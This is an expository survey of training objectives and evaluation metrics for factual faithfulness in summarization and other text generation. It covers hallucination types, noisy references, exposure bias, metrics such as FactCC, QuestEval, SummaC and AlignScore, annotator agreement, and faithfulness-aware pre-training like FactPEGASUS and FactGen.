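# Training objectives for factual faithfulness in text generation

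## Faithfulness to a source, and why ordinary training does not secure it

Many language systems perform conditional text generation, which means they write text based on other text or data. They might summarize a news article, describe a table, or answer a question from a set of documents. A good output is fluent and also faithful, meaning that the input supports everything in it. Models are far more reliably fluent than faithful. To narrow that gap, researchers have proposed new training objectives, which are the quantities that training raises or lowers.

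*FactGen* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this failure. According to the input sentence, the English footballer Lampard had scored more goals for club and country in less than a year than Carrick had in his whole career. A model called BART summarized this as "Steven Gerrard has outscored Carrick in his entire career." The summary reads well and keeps the comparison, but the input never mentions Gerrard. The paper reports similar errors in other tasks. From a table that listed the organ as Samuel Scheidt's instrument, BART produced a composer "for Piano". In a dialogue where the assigned persona owned a German shepherd, it produced a Siberian husky named Bacon.

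### Faithful, true, or both

An output's source is the document, table or set of passages it is supposed to be based on. The reference is the human-written text paired with a source in a dataset. Faithfulness is a relation between the output and the source only. In many papers it is called factual consistency, and in older ones often "factuality", which can be confusing because factuality, in the stricter sense, means agreement with facts about the world, whether or not the source contains them.

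Suppose a source consists of one mistaken sentence: "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923." The bridge opened in 1932. An output that gives 1923 is faithful but false, and an output that gives 1932 is true but unfaithful. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries by large language models, applies the same rule: given a passage in which water has a smell, the statement that water is odorless counts as a hallucination. (Gerrard did in fact score far more career goals than Carrick, so BART's sentence may well be true. It is still not a summary of that source.)

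Unsupported output is called hallucination, and *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides it into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination distorts material in the source, while an extrinsic one adds material that is not there. One of the paper's test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. A system that called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor" made an intrinsic error, since both the name and the office were in the article. A system that wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" made an extrinsic error.

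Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, define the two types of error slightly differently. An intrinsic error contradicts the source, while an extrinsic error is neither supported nor contradicted by it. In their example, the source describes an earthquake in northern Italy. The summary moves it to central Italy, which is an intrinsic error, and adds seven deaths and more than 100 injuries, which is an extrinsic error. The distinction is not always clear, however. According to the source, there were no immediate reports of injuries, so a reader could fairly call the added casualties a contradiction too.

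Maynez and colleagues thought that adding true information not found in the source should not count as an error if it made the summary better, but they noted that the field had no consensus on this. Of the summaries from the best system they tested, 73.1% contained a hallucination, and only 7.8% were unfaithful but true in the unanimous view of three annotators.

### How the models generate, and what they learn from

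A generation model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. In an encoder-decoder model such as BART, an encoder network turns the source into numerical vectors, and a decoder network uses them to write the output. Decoder-only models, such as those in the GPT family, use a single network that writes the output as a continuation of the source text.

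Training normally has two stages. Pre-training uses a very large body of general text and gives the model its command of language. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a task with pairs of sources and references. The standard fine-tuning objective is maximum likelihood, which means minimizing the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the source, $y$ the reference, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ the reference tokens before that position. Take the reference "Lampard outscored Carrick", with each word as one token, and let the model give the three correct tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.51 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 1.31. It would be zero only if the model gave every reference token a probability of 1.

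After training, a decoding method turns the model's probabilities into text. The simplest method, greedy search, takes the most probable token at each step. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) explain in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* that this can miss the most probable sequence, because that sequence may not begin with the most probable token. Beam search keeps the $k$ most probable partial outputs at each step and returns the best complete one, which takes roughly $k$ times as much computation.

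No term in the ordinary training loss measures whether the source supports the output. A model can learn to be faithful from this loss only indirectly, by imitating references that are themselves faithful. This indirect learning fails in several places, in newer systems as well as older ones. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) still sorts the causes of hallucination in large language models into data, training and inference.

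### References that go beyond their source

Most early experiments on faithfulness use one or both of two news datasets. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, built from 226,711 BBC articles, with the introductory sentence of each article as the reference and the rest as the source. CNN/DailyMail consists of longer articles with several bullet points each, which researchers usually join into one summary, as *Newsroom* (2018) notes. The version in *Get To The Point* (2017) has 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens and summaries averaging 56. XSum rewards copying less, since Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words in its references do not occur in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and DailyMail.

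Most faithfulness experiments on these datasets date from 2020 to 2023 and used models far smaller than today's. The large version of BART, for example, has 12 encoder layers, 12 decoder layers and about 400 million parameters. Results at that scale can show how an objective works, but they may not hold for current systems.

XSum uses the introduction of a news article as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. Journalists write introductions for people who have not yet read the article, so they include details such as a first name, a year or a job title that the body may never repeat. The source then does not support those details in the reference. For 500 XSum test articles, Maynez and colleagues had three trained annotators mark the unsupported, or hallucinated, words in the references and in the outputs of four systems. The table gives the percentage of summaries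 in which all three annotators agreed on at least one hallucinated word.

| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written references | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Recurrent network that can copy source words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer without pre-training | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer with pre-training | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |

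The rate for XSum references is therefore 76.9%. Later papers often round it. *FACTPEGASUS* (Wan and Bansal, 2022), for example, gives 70% and cites Maynez and colleagues, whose introduction uses the phrase "more than 70%" for single-sentence summaries in general. The measure is strict, since one unsupported first name is enough to count a summary as unfaithful. An unfaithful reference can still be true, and Maynez and colleagues presumed that these were, though they did not check.

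But a model cannot learn the journalist's knowledge from such a pair. It can learn to add a year or a first name, and then it has to supply a plausible one. The four systems' extrinsic rates are all within ten percentage points of the references' rate, which is roughly what imitation would produce. Their intrinsic rates, however, are more than twice as high as the references', so noisy references cannot be the only cause.

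Other tasks have the same problem. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, found extra information in 62% of the references in WikiBio, a dataset of biographical tables and matching sentences. One table describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer, and its reference adds that he played in the Seattle band Silkworm, which no system could work out from the table. CNN/DailyMail is cleaner but not clean: according to *Averaging Bias* (2026), some of its references end in hyperlinks or teasers for other articles. In medicine, *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024) reports that two experts marked 286 unsupported items in 100 summaries written by doctors, when they compared each summary with the account of the hospital stay that was to serve as its source. (The experts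 agreed on only about half of them.)

The clearest evidence that models can do worse than their references comes from dialogue. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) studied three datasets in which people chat while looking at a snippet of background text. Linguists found unsupported material in 62.0% of a sample of 200 replies from one of these datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia. A GPT-2 model fine-tuned on that dataset reached 81.2%. Across three models and three datasets, the model had a higher rate than the human replies in eight of nine cases. The exception, at 36.0%, was a model trained with special control tokens that steer it toward the snippet, but 42.0% of its replies were supported by the snippet and did not fit the conversation, mostly because they copied large chunks of the snippet. About half of the hallucinations in the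 human replies were opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which are normal in conversation and are faults only if the goal is to stick to the snippet.

### Pre-training on text that nothing visible determines

Better references would not fully solve the problem, because a model may learn to fill gaps before it sees any reference. *BART* (2019) describes a typical pre-training task. The researchers replace random spans of a document, three tokens long on average, with a single mask symbol each and train the model to reconstruct the original. The remaining text often determines what is missing, but often it does not. If the word "Lampard" is masked in an article that names him once, many footballers would fit. The loss still falls if the model gives the right name a higher probability, which it can do only by recall or by guessing. Lan and colleagues argue that random masking therefore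 trains models to generate unfaithful text from the start.

There is some direct evidence that summarizers draw on memory in this way. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* (2021) compares a summarizer's word predictions with those of models that receive no source document. In some CNN/DailyMail cases, a language model with neither the article nor fine-tuning was confident of the next word, and more confident than a fine-tuned summarizer without the article. The paper concludes that the language model had probably memorized certain articles along with their summaries. In some XSum cases, the summarizer's wording instead followed phrases common in that dataset's training summaries.

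Still, pre-training seems to do more good than harm. The last two rows of the table above compare the same kind of network with and without pre-trained weights. The pre-trained one produced more faithful summaries (26.9% against 20.7%), even though its weights came from BERT, which also learned by filling in randomly masked words. The case against random masking is therefore only that pre-training might help more if the visible text supported what the model has to write.

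### Human prefixes in training, the model's own in use

During maximum likelihood training, the model predicts each token from the reference tokens before it, $y_{<t}$. During generation, it predicts from its own earlier tokens instead. Ranzato and colleagues called this mismatch exposure bias. Because the model never learns in training how to continue after its own mistakes, one wrong token can lead to others. If a summarizer starts with "Steven", then "Gerrard" is a likely next word, whatever the source contains.

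Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination. They trained German–English translation models on medical text and tested them on other material, including subtitles and the Koran. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. One model rendered a line warning the reader not to listen to deniers as "Do not drive or use machines." The models hallucinated in 1–2% of translations of medical text and 33–35% of translations of the other material. Wang and Sennrich then fine-tuned the models with minimum risk training, in which the model generates several translations and learns to lower their expected error against the reference. Hallucinations on the unfamiliar material fell from 35% to 29% in one setting and from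 33% to 26% in another.

To explain the drop, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of the correct translation and to those of a random sentence of the same length, using unfamiliar material. The ordinary model gave clearly higher probability to the correct translation only for the first few tokens. After that the probabilities were about equal, so a translation that began wrongly incurred almost no further penalty. Wider beams made matters worse because they kept more bad openings in the search long enough to be selected.

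How much exposure bias contributes is disputed, and Wang and Sennrich cite earlier claims that its role is overstated. Their experiment does not isolate it, because minimum risk training both exposes the model to its own outputs and scores whole outputs instead of single tokens. Either change could account for part of the improvement. A translation unrelated to its source is also a more extreme failure than a swapped name. Still, the concern persists with newer models. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) treats exposure bias as a problem for compressed reasoning models and addresses it by having the compressed model write its own text while a stronger model supplies the target for each token.

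Maximum likelihood also does not distinguish faithful from unfaithful alternatives to the reference, and this would remain true even if the model never strayed from a human prefix. In the three-token example, the model gave "Lampard" a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for other first words. The loss is 1.31 whether the model puts all of that 0.4 on "Gerrard" or on "Carrick", which could begin a faithful sentence such as "Carrick trails Lampard". Label smoothing, a common refinement, also treats the two names alike, because it spreads a little of the target probability evenly across tokens outside the reference.

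The same holds for whole outputs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, point out that a model with zero loss would assign zero probability to every text except the reference, and that the objective does not rank imperfect outputs against each other. Yet beam search uses the model's probabilities to choose among imperfect outputs. Liu and colleagues found that BART's probabilities favored the better of two candidate summaries only slightly more often than chance.

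## How faithfulness is scored automatically and by people

To train a model to prefer faithful outputs, researchers need a way to tell which outputs are faithful. People can check a few hundred, but training may involve hundreds of thousands, so researchers rely mostly on automatic scores, known as faithfulness metrics. They use these metrics to filter training data, rank a model's candidate outputs, supply rewards in reinforcement learning and evaluate the finished model. The model can therefore learn a metric's errors, and testing it with the same metric may not reveal them.

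Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, used a BART summarizer to generate several candidates for each XSum article and kept the one that scored highest on the FactCC metric. The average FactCC score rose from 23.9 to 38.5, but the average on another metric, QuestEval, fell slightly. When Cao and Wang read the selected summaries, they found that some had scored highest because of peculiar words and were no more factual. Human judges still found the selected summaries more factual than the ordinary ones in 23.7% of comparisons and less factual in 4.7%.

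### Overlap with a reference

ROUGE, the traditional metric for summaries, measures how much of a reference summary reappears in the output, without using the source. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

This works against faithful models when the reference itself contains a hallucination. In the example of Michael Dahlquist, the reference ends with "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm", but the table gives Seattle, Washington, only as his birthplace. Three possible endings contain the following shares of those seven words (their ROUGE-1 recall):

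- "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead": 5/7, or 0.71
- "a drummer from Seattle, Washington": 3/7, or 0.43
- "a drummer": 2/7, or 0.29

The ending that names the wrong band scores highest because it still matches "in", "the" and "band". A model that doesn't name a band loses those matches. Dhingra and colleagues, who devised the example, scored the complete sentences, which share a name and dates. ROUGE gave 0.77 to the Grateful Dead version and 0.70 to the one ending in "Seattle, Washington", but the shortest version scored highest, at 0.79.

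Even with a perfect reference, a single word can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its word overlap with the reference. Huang and colleagues compare "I am having vacation in Hawaii" with the same sentence plus "not". The negated sentence contains all six words of the original and four of its five word pairs.

Dhingra and colleagues also asked people to compare texts from 13 settings of one table-to-text model. The correlation between ROUGE and the human preferences was −0.59, so tuning the model by ROUGE would have tended to favor the settings people liked less.

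Their replacement, PARENT, checks the output against both the reference and the table. Its precision for word sequences of length $n$ is

$$E_p^n = \frac{\sum_{g} \left[ r(g) + (1-r(g))\,w(g) \right] c(g)}{\sum_{g} c(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the sequences in the output, $c(g)$ is how often each occurs there, $r(g)$ is the share of those occurrences that the reference matches, and $w(g)$ is, in the simplest version, the share of the words in $g$ that also occur in the table. "Washington" is missing from the reference but present in the table, so it earns full credit. "Grateful" is in neither and earns none. For recall, PARENT weights each sequence in the reference by $w(g)$, so an output loses nothing by leaving out "Silkworm". It also measures how much of the table the output covers, and the final score combines precision with recall.

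PARENT ranked the three Dahlquist sentences correctly, and its correlation with human judgments across the 13 settings was 0.76. On single pairs of texts, it agreed with the human choice only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also gives full credit for anything in the reference, even if the source doesn't support it. Dhingra and colleagues thought it unlikely that a system would produce "Silkworm" unprompted. That is reasonable for a band name but less so for a common guess such as a nationality.

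### Classifiers trained without human labels

The other metrics compare the output with the source directly. The first obstacle was a lack of labelled examples, so Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, generated their own from sentences in CNN/DailyMail articles to train FactCC. The correct examples were the original sentences and paraphrases made by translating them into another language and back. For the incorrect ones, they swapped a name, as when "Charlton coach Guy Luzon had said" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux had said", swapped a number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not". They also doubled or dropped random words so that the classifier would tolerate clumsy text. They then fine-tuned BERT on about a million examples to classify a sentence as consistent or inconsistent with an article.

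FactCC reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2% on 503 hand-labelled sentences from real summarizers. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on faithful and unfaithful examples, so guessing gives 50%.) The same network trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, reached 51.5%. But FactCC can only learn to detect the kinds of errors that its rules produce. The rules swap in names from the same article, so the training data contain few examples of names that don't appear in the article, which are a common error on XSum. FactCC also checks each summary sentence alone, so it can miss errors in the order of events or in what a pronoun refers to.

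Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, looked below the level of the sentence. Their metric, DAE (some papers call it DEP-Entail), works on dependency arcs, which are grammatical links between two words, such as a verb and its subject. It proceeds as follows:

1. A parser finds the arcs in the output. "Gerrard outscored Carrick" has one from the verb to its subject and one to its object.
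2. An encoder reads the source and the output together and produces a vector for each word.
3. For each arc, a classifier takes the vectors of the two words and the type of link, and estimates the probability that the source supports the relation.
4. The score is the average over all arcs.

For BART's sentence about Gerrard, a good classifier would give the subject arc a low probability and the object arc a high one, which locates the error. Goyal and Durrett define a sentence as unfaithful if any arc is unsupported, but they score it by averaging the arc probabilities, so a sentence with nine arcs at 1 and one at 0 still scores 0.9. They tried taking the minimum instead and found it very unstable.

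Goyal and Durrett created the training labels using a paraphrasing model, which wrote ten versions of each sentence. They assumed that the lowest-ranked versions were the worst. They labeled arcs as supported if they also occurred in the original or in a trusted paraphrase, and labeled most new arcs in the worst versions as unsupported. These labels matched hand annotation 82% of the time. In a test with 373 pairs of summary sentences, one correct and one incorrect, DAE scored the correct sentence higher in 83.6% of pairs, compared with 83.9% for people. The test was fairly easy because each pair came with a single source sentence instead of an article.

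### Questions and answers

QuestEval, from Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, rests on the idea that a faithful summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. One model takes each name and noun in the summary and writes a question to which it is the answer. A second model then answers the question from the source, or marks it as unanswerable. The precision score is

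$$\mathrm{Prec}(D,S)=\frac{1}{|Q(S)|}\sum_{(q,r)\in Q(S)} F_1\big(A(D,q),\, r\big)$$

where $D$ is the source, $S$ the summary, $Q(S)$ the set of questions $q$ and answers $r$ drawn from the summary, and $A(D,q)$ the answer found in the source. $F_1$ measures the overlap in words between the two answers. For BART's sentence, the question "Who has outscored Carrick?" would give "Gerrard" from the summary and "Lampard" from the source, which scores zero. So would "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics", even though they mean the same thing.

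QuestEval also computes recall by generating questions from the source and checking whether they can be answered from the summary, with more weight on questions that a learned model rates as important. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so covering more of the article can raise a summary's score without making it more faithful. On human-rated CNN/DailyMail summaries, the correlation with consistency ratings was 0.42 for the full score, 0.47 for precision alone, and 0.11 for ROUGE-1 with one reference. Precision alone would thus be the better measure of faithfulness, but later papers such as *CLIFF* usually report the combined score.

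### Entailment between parts of the texts

Faithfulness can be scored with entailment models, which judge whether one text follows from another. However, these models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences and do badly on whole articles. *SUMMAC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) includes an example in which such a model gave a probability of 0.91 that an article entailed its summary, although nothing in the article supported the summary's third sentence.

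The SummaC metric splits the article and the summary into sentences, pairs each article sentence with each summary sentence, and runs the entailment model on every pair. The table gives the entailment probabilities for the same example, which has four article sentences and three summary sentences.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
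| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simple version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the best support any article sentence gives to the corresponding summary sentence. Here the values are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. The score is their average, 0.67, and it would be 0.985 without the unsupported third sentence.

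A single wrong entailment probability can distort a column's maximum, so a second version uses the whole column. It counts how many values fall into each of 50 ranges and learns a weight for each range. With only five ranges, the column for summary sentence 1 would have two values in the lowest, one in the middle and one in the highest. This version raised balanced accuracy on six datasets from 72.1% to 74.4%.

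Small implementation choices can change scores considerably, and two papers that both report "SummaC" may not have computed the same thing. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries*, found that the public code for SummaC subtracted the probability of contradiction from that of entailment, a step the SummaC paper does not mention. In their tests, the simple version scored 69.0% with the subtraction and 75.1% without it. Neither matches the published 72.1%, probably because Laban and colleagues had tuned its decision thresholds on the test data, as they confirmed to Glover and colleagues. Steen, Opitz and colleagues (2023), in *With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness*, found that the subtraction helped on other datasets, mostly in dialogue.

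Splitting the source into sentences also fails when a summary sentence combines facts from two places in the article, because no single article sentence entails it. AlignScore partly addresses this by using larger pieces of the source. It scores each output sentence against every source chunk of about 350 tokens, keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages the results (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024, *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*). The scoring model was trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of task, including entailment, question answering and fact verification.

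AlignScore can still misjudge sentences because of small differences in spelling or number formatting. Given a source that put the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 ft, it gave 0.98 to a sentence with "2,000 ft" and 0.02 to the same sentence with "2000 ft". It also gave 0.97 to a sentence that changed Marie Louise to "Mari Louze". Wang and colleagues trained a variant, LIM-RA, on about a tenth as much data, which they had cleaned and supplemented with altered names and numbers. LIM-RA gave 0.86 to the "2000 ft" sentence and 0.44 to the "Mari Louze" sentence.

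### Language-model judges and claim-level checkers

Most current evaluations use a general language model to judge faithfulness, as do many benchmarks of answers from supplied documents. The prompt contains the source, the output and an instruction to decide whether the source supports the output. In some evaluations the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and in others it checks the output sentence by sentence. This method needs no additional training data and can produce an explanation for each verdict, but the verdict can change with the wording of the prompt and the version of the model.

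Wang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, with no examples and with ten, as a judge of whether each claim was consistent with the source, lacked evidence or contradicted it. LIM-RA, a much smaller trained classifier, did better. The test was in 2024 and used a model far weaker than today's, so it doesn't show how trained classifiers compare with current judges. FaithBench is a harder test because it consists of summaries on which popular detectors, including GPT-4o as a judge, disagreed. The best detectors were right only about half the time on it, but cases chosen for disagreement will make any detector look worse than it is on ordinary text.

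Claim-level checkers break the output into short statements with one fact each, check each statement against the source, and report the share that the source supports. In an example from *TRUE* (2022), a benchmark for metrics, the source reports that the American conservative Phyllis Schlafly died at 92, but the summary gives her age as 87. A checker might split the summary into three claims: that she was a conservative activist, that she has died, and that she was 87. The source supports two of the three, for a score of 0.67. That score doesn't reflect how bad the error is, but the checker also shows which claim to fix.

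Checking smaller units of text does not always make scoring more accurate. Glover and colleagues used a rule-based method to split summary sentences into short single-fact spans, then checked each span against the most relevant article sentences. Balanced accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 76.1% for whole summary sentences. A language model can write cleaner claims than those rules, but any splitting method can lose the connections between claims.

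### How well the metrics agree with people

Many early papers tested a metric by checking whether it ranked whole systems in the same order as people did. *TRUE* argues that this shows little about how well the metric judges single outputs, and filtering training data or ranking candidates depends on those judgments. Its benchmark therefore combines 11 human-labelled datasets and evaluates metrics by ROC AUC, the chance that a metric scores a random faithful output above a random unfaithful one. Guessing gives 50%, as with balanced accuracy.

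The table's first three columns give balanced accuracy reported by Laban and colleagues, and the last two give ROC AUC reported by Wang and colleagues. XSumFaith consists of the XSum labels from Maynez and colleagues. In SummEdits, GPT-3.5 inserted errors into correct summaries from ten domains. The TRUE column leaves out three datasets so that the metrics are tested on unfamiliar material. "Name matching" only checks whether names in the output also appear in the source.

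| Metric | SummaC benchmark (six datasets) | XSumFaith only | FRANK only | TRUE (eight datasets) | SummEdits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name matching | 56.8 | 63.3 | 60.9 | 59.3 | 56.8 |
| FactCC | 62.8 | 57.6 | 59.4 | – | – |
| DAE | 64.2 | 50.8 | 61.7 | – | – |
| QuestEval | 69.4 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| SummaC (learned version) | 74.4 | 66.4 | 81.6 | 78.7 | 59.6 |
| AlignScore | – | – | – | 82.0 | 80.6 |
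| LIM-RA | – | – | – | 83.3 | 84.6 |

DAE nearly matched people on sentence pairs but was at chance on XSumFaith. Name matching beat FactCC, DAE and QuestEval on that dataset, presumably because so many XSum errors are added names. QuestEval and SummaC were not much better than guessing on SummEdits, so a metric that works on the errors of older summarizers may miss those of a language model. The balanced accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Laban and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each dataset. This tuning requires labelled data, which a new application may not have.

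Cao and Wang compared metrics with errors that people marked in summaries from BART and PEGASUS, another pre-trained summarizer. The table gives each metric's correlation with the percentage of tokens inside an error, so a good metric should have a strongly negative correlation.

| Metric | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| FactCC | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.13 | −0.06 |

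On XSum, FactCC scores were almost uncorrelated with how much of a summary was wrong. Even QuestEval's correlation of −0.43 accounts for less than a fifth of the variation.

Speed also affects which metrics researchers can use in training. On one graphics processor, Laban and colleagues could score about 23 documents a minute with QuestEval, 433 with SummaC and 13,900 with FactCC. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every output the model generates, which favors the fast metrics over the more accurate ones.

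Combining metrics helps because different methods make different mistakes. In Steen and colleagues' comparison, SummaC, a large entailment model and a question-based method each had an average ROC AUC of about 81 on TRUE, and an ensemble of the three reached 86. But metrics also share some weaknesses. *TRUE* found that all its metrics had trouble with long inputs and personal statements. Steen and colleagues give the example of the reply "yes, i love american pancakes, they are like scotch pancakes", which annotators accepted because the comparison comes from the source. An entailment model tends to reject it because no source could support the speaker's love of pancakes. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) found that the three metrics it tested were all generally weakest on errors in how sentences connect.

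### How people annotate, and how far they agree

All these figures treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree about faithfulness too. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Suppose two annotators each call 85% of sentences faithful and agree on 90% of them. By chance alone they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5%, so kappa is only 0.61. (Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators.)

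Agreement between annotators varies widely with the design of the study. When Kryściński and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a sentence was consistent with an article, the workers' agreement (kappa) was 0.16. It rose to 0.25 when they saw passages highlighted by a version of FactCC. The researchers considered crowd labels too unreliable for their test set and labelled it themselves.

Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, got much better agreement from crowd workers by making the task more concrete. Workers had to pass a qualification test, and the researchers kept checking them with planted errors. Three people read each summary sentence in context and decided whether it was factual. If not, they chose from seven types of error, such as a wrong name, a wrong time or place, a pronoun with no clear referent,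 or information missing from the article. Kappa over 4,942 sentences was 0.58 for whether a sentence was factual. It was 0.39 for the type of error, even among sentences that all three had rejected. The majority verdict agreed closely with an expert on a small sample (kappa 0.86).

Experienced annotators still disagree. For *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang hired two fluent English speakers who had long practice judging summaries. The annotators saw an article with two system summaries and marked each span that contained an intrinsic or extrinsic error. If a detail was missing from the article but they could confirm it on Wikipedia, they marked it as world knowledge instead of an error. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on CNN/DailyMail. Marking exact spans is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict, and the annotators discussed and resolved their differences after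 every 50 articles, so the final labels should be better than these figures suggest.

Agreement was higher when Cao and Wang asked three judges the simpler question of which of two summaries was more factual. The judges compared summaries from different systems with those of an ordinary fine-tuned model, and could call a tie. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.62 on XSum and 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail. This kind of comparison can show that a new objective improved on an old one, but a tie can mean either that both summaries are faithful or that both are equally wrong.

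## Pre-training on sentences that the rest of a document supports

BART's random masking requires the model to guess. One remedy is to hide only text that the rest of the document supports. Two groups have tried this, both by adapting an objective from *PEGASUS*. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) designed that objective to improve summaries in general and did not consider faithfulness.

### Gap sentence generation

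Zhang and colleagues expected a model to learn summarization faster if its pre-training already resembled summarization. Documents with human summaries are scarce, so they made imitations out of ordinary documents, a method they called gap sentence generation:

1. Score every sentence in the document for importance.
2. Remove the highest-scoring sentences and put a mask symbol in each gap.
3. Train the model, with the usual maximum likelihood loss, to write the removed sentences as one text from what remains.

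The importance of a sentence $x_i$ in a document $D$ is its word overlap with everything else in the document:

$$s_i = \mathrm{ROUGE1\text{-}F1}(x_i,\; D \setminus \{x_i\})$$

In tests with a smaller model, removing 30% of sentences by this rule led to ROUGE scores after fine-tuning that were at least as good as those from removing random or opening sentences. The final model had 568 million parameters. One version was pre-trained on C4, a cleaned collection of 350 million web pages, and another on HugeNews, a collection of 1.5 billion articles from news and news-like sites. Zhang and colleagues selected 45% of sentences for these models but left a fifth of the selected ones visible to encourage some copying. The HugeNews version raised the best ROUGE-2 score on XSum from 22.27 to 24.56, and human raters gave its XSum summaries the same average score as the references, 3.0 out of 5. Matching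 the references' score is not evidence of faithfulness, because many XSum references contain unsupported details.

The selection rule has a weakness that a little algebra makes plain. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of the sentence's words that recur in the rest of the document and the share of the rest's words that occur in the sentence. If $m_i$ words match and the whole document has $N$ words, this simplifies to

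$$s_i = \frac{2m_i}{N}$$

Since $N$ is the same for every sentence, the rule picks the sentences with the most words that recur elsewhere in the document, and words that appear nowhere else do not lower the score. In a 400-word document, a 20-word sentence whose words all recur scores 0.10. A 40-word sentence with ten words that do not recur scores 0.15 and is selected instead, although the model may be unable to infer those ten words from the rest of the document.

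Wan and Bansal illustrate the problem with a document about a fire in Seattle that has one sentence about a fire in Denver. The Denver sentence shares the most words with the others, so ROUGE selects it. The model must then generate that sentence from a text that mentions only the Seattle fire. Overlap-based selection is still used. *LOCOST* (2024), a summarizer for long documents, applies it to C4 without checking whether the rest of the document supports the selected sentences, as the earlier models LongT5 and PEGASUS-X did.

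### Two rules for choosing supported sentences

Wan and Bansal's model, FactPEGASUS, adds a faithfulness metric to the score:

$$s_i = \mathrm{ROUGE}(x_i,\; D \setminus \{x_i\}) + \mathrm{FactCC}(x_i,\; D \setminus \{x_i\})$$

FactCC gives 1 if it judges the sentence consistent with the rest of the document and 0 if not. Here is the rule at work on an invented 100-word document with four sentences, where C is the sentence about Denver:

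| Sentence | Words that recur elsewhere | ROUGE | FactCC | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 0.38 | 1 | 1.38 |
| B | 11 | 0.22 | 1 | 1.22 |
| C | 22 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| D | 13 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.26 |

ROUGE alone would select C, but the combined score selects A. B also scores far higher than C, despite having half as much overlap. Because ROUGE lies between 0 and 1, a sentence that fails FactCC cannot score higher than one that passes. FactCC therefore works almost as a filter, and ROUGE ranks the sentences that pass.

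The FactCC check can still let unsupported sentences through. Running it on every sentence of a web-scale corpus would have taken too much compute, so Wan and Bansal ran it only on the five sentences with the highest ROUGE scores. If all five fail, the one with the highest score still becomes the target. FactCC is also poor at catching names that the source lacks, so it may pass many sentences like the one about Denver.

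Lan and colleagues dropped ROUGE altogether in FactGen. A general entailment model, not trained on any of the later tasks, estimates how strongly the rest of the document entails each sentence. The top 15% of sentences become the target, and 15% of those stay in the input so that the generation model learns to make full use of the input. In a 20-sentence document, the target is three sentences, and there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is still in the input.

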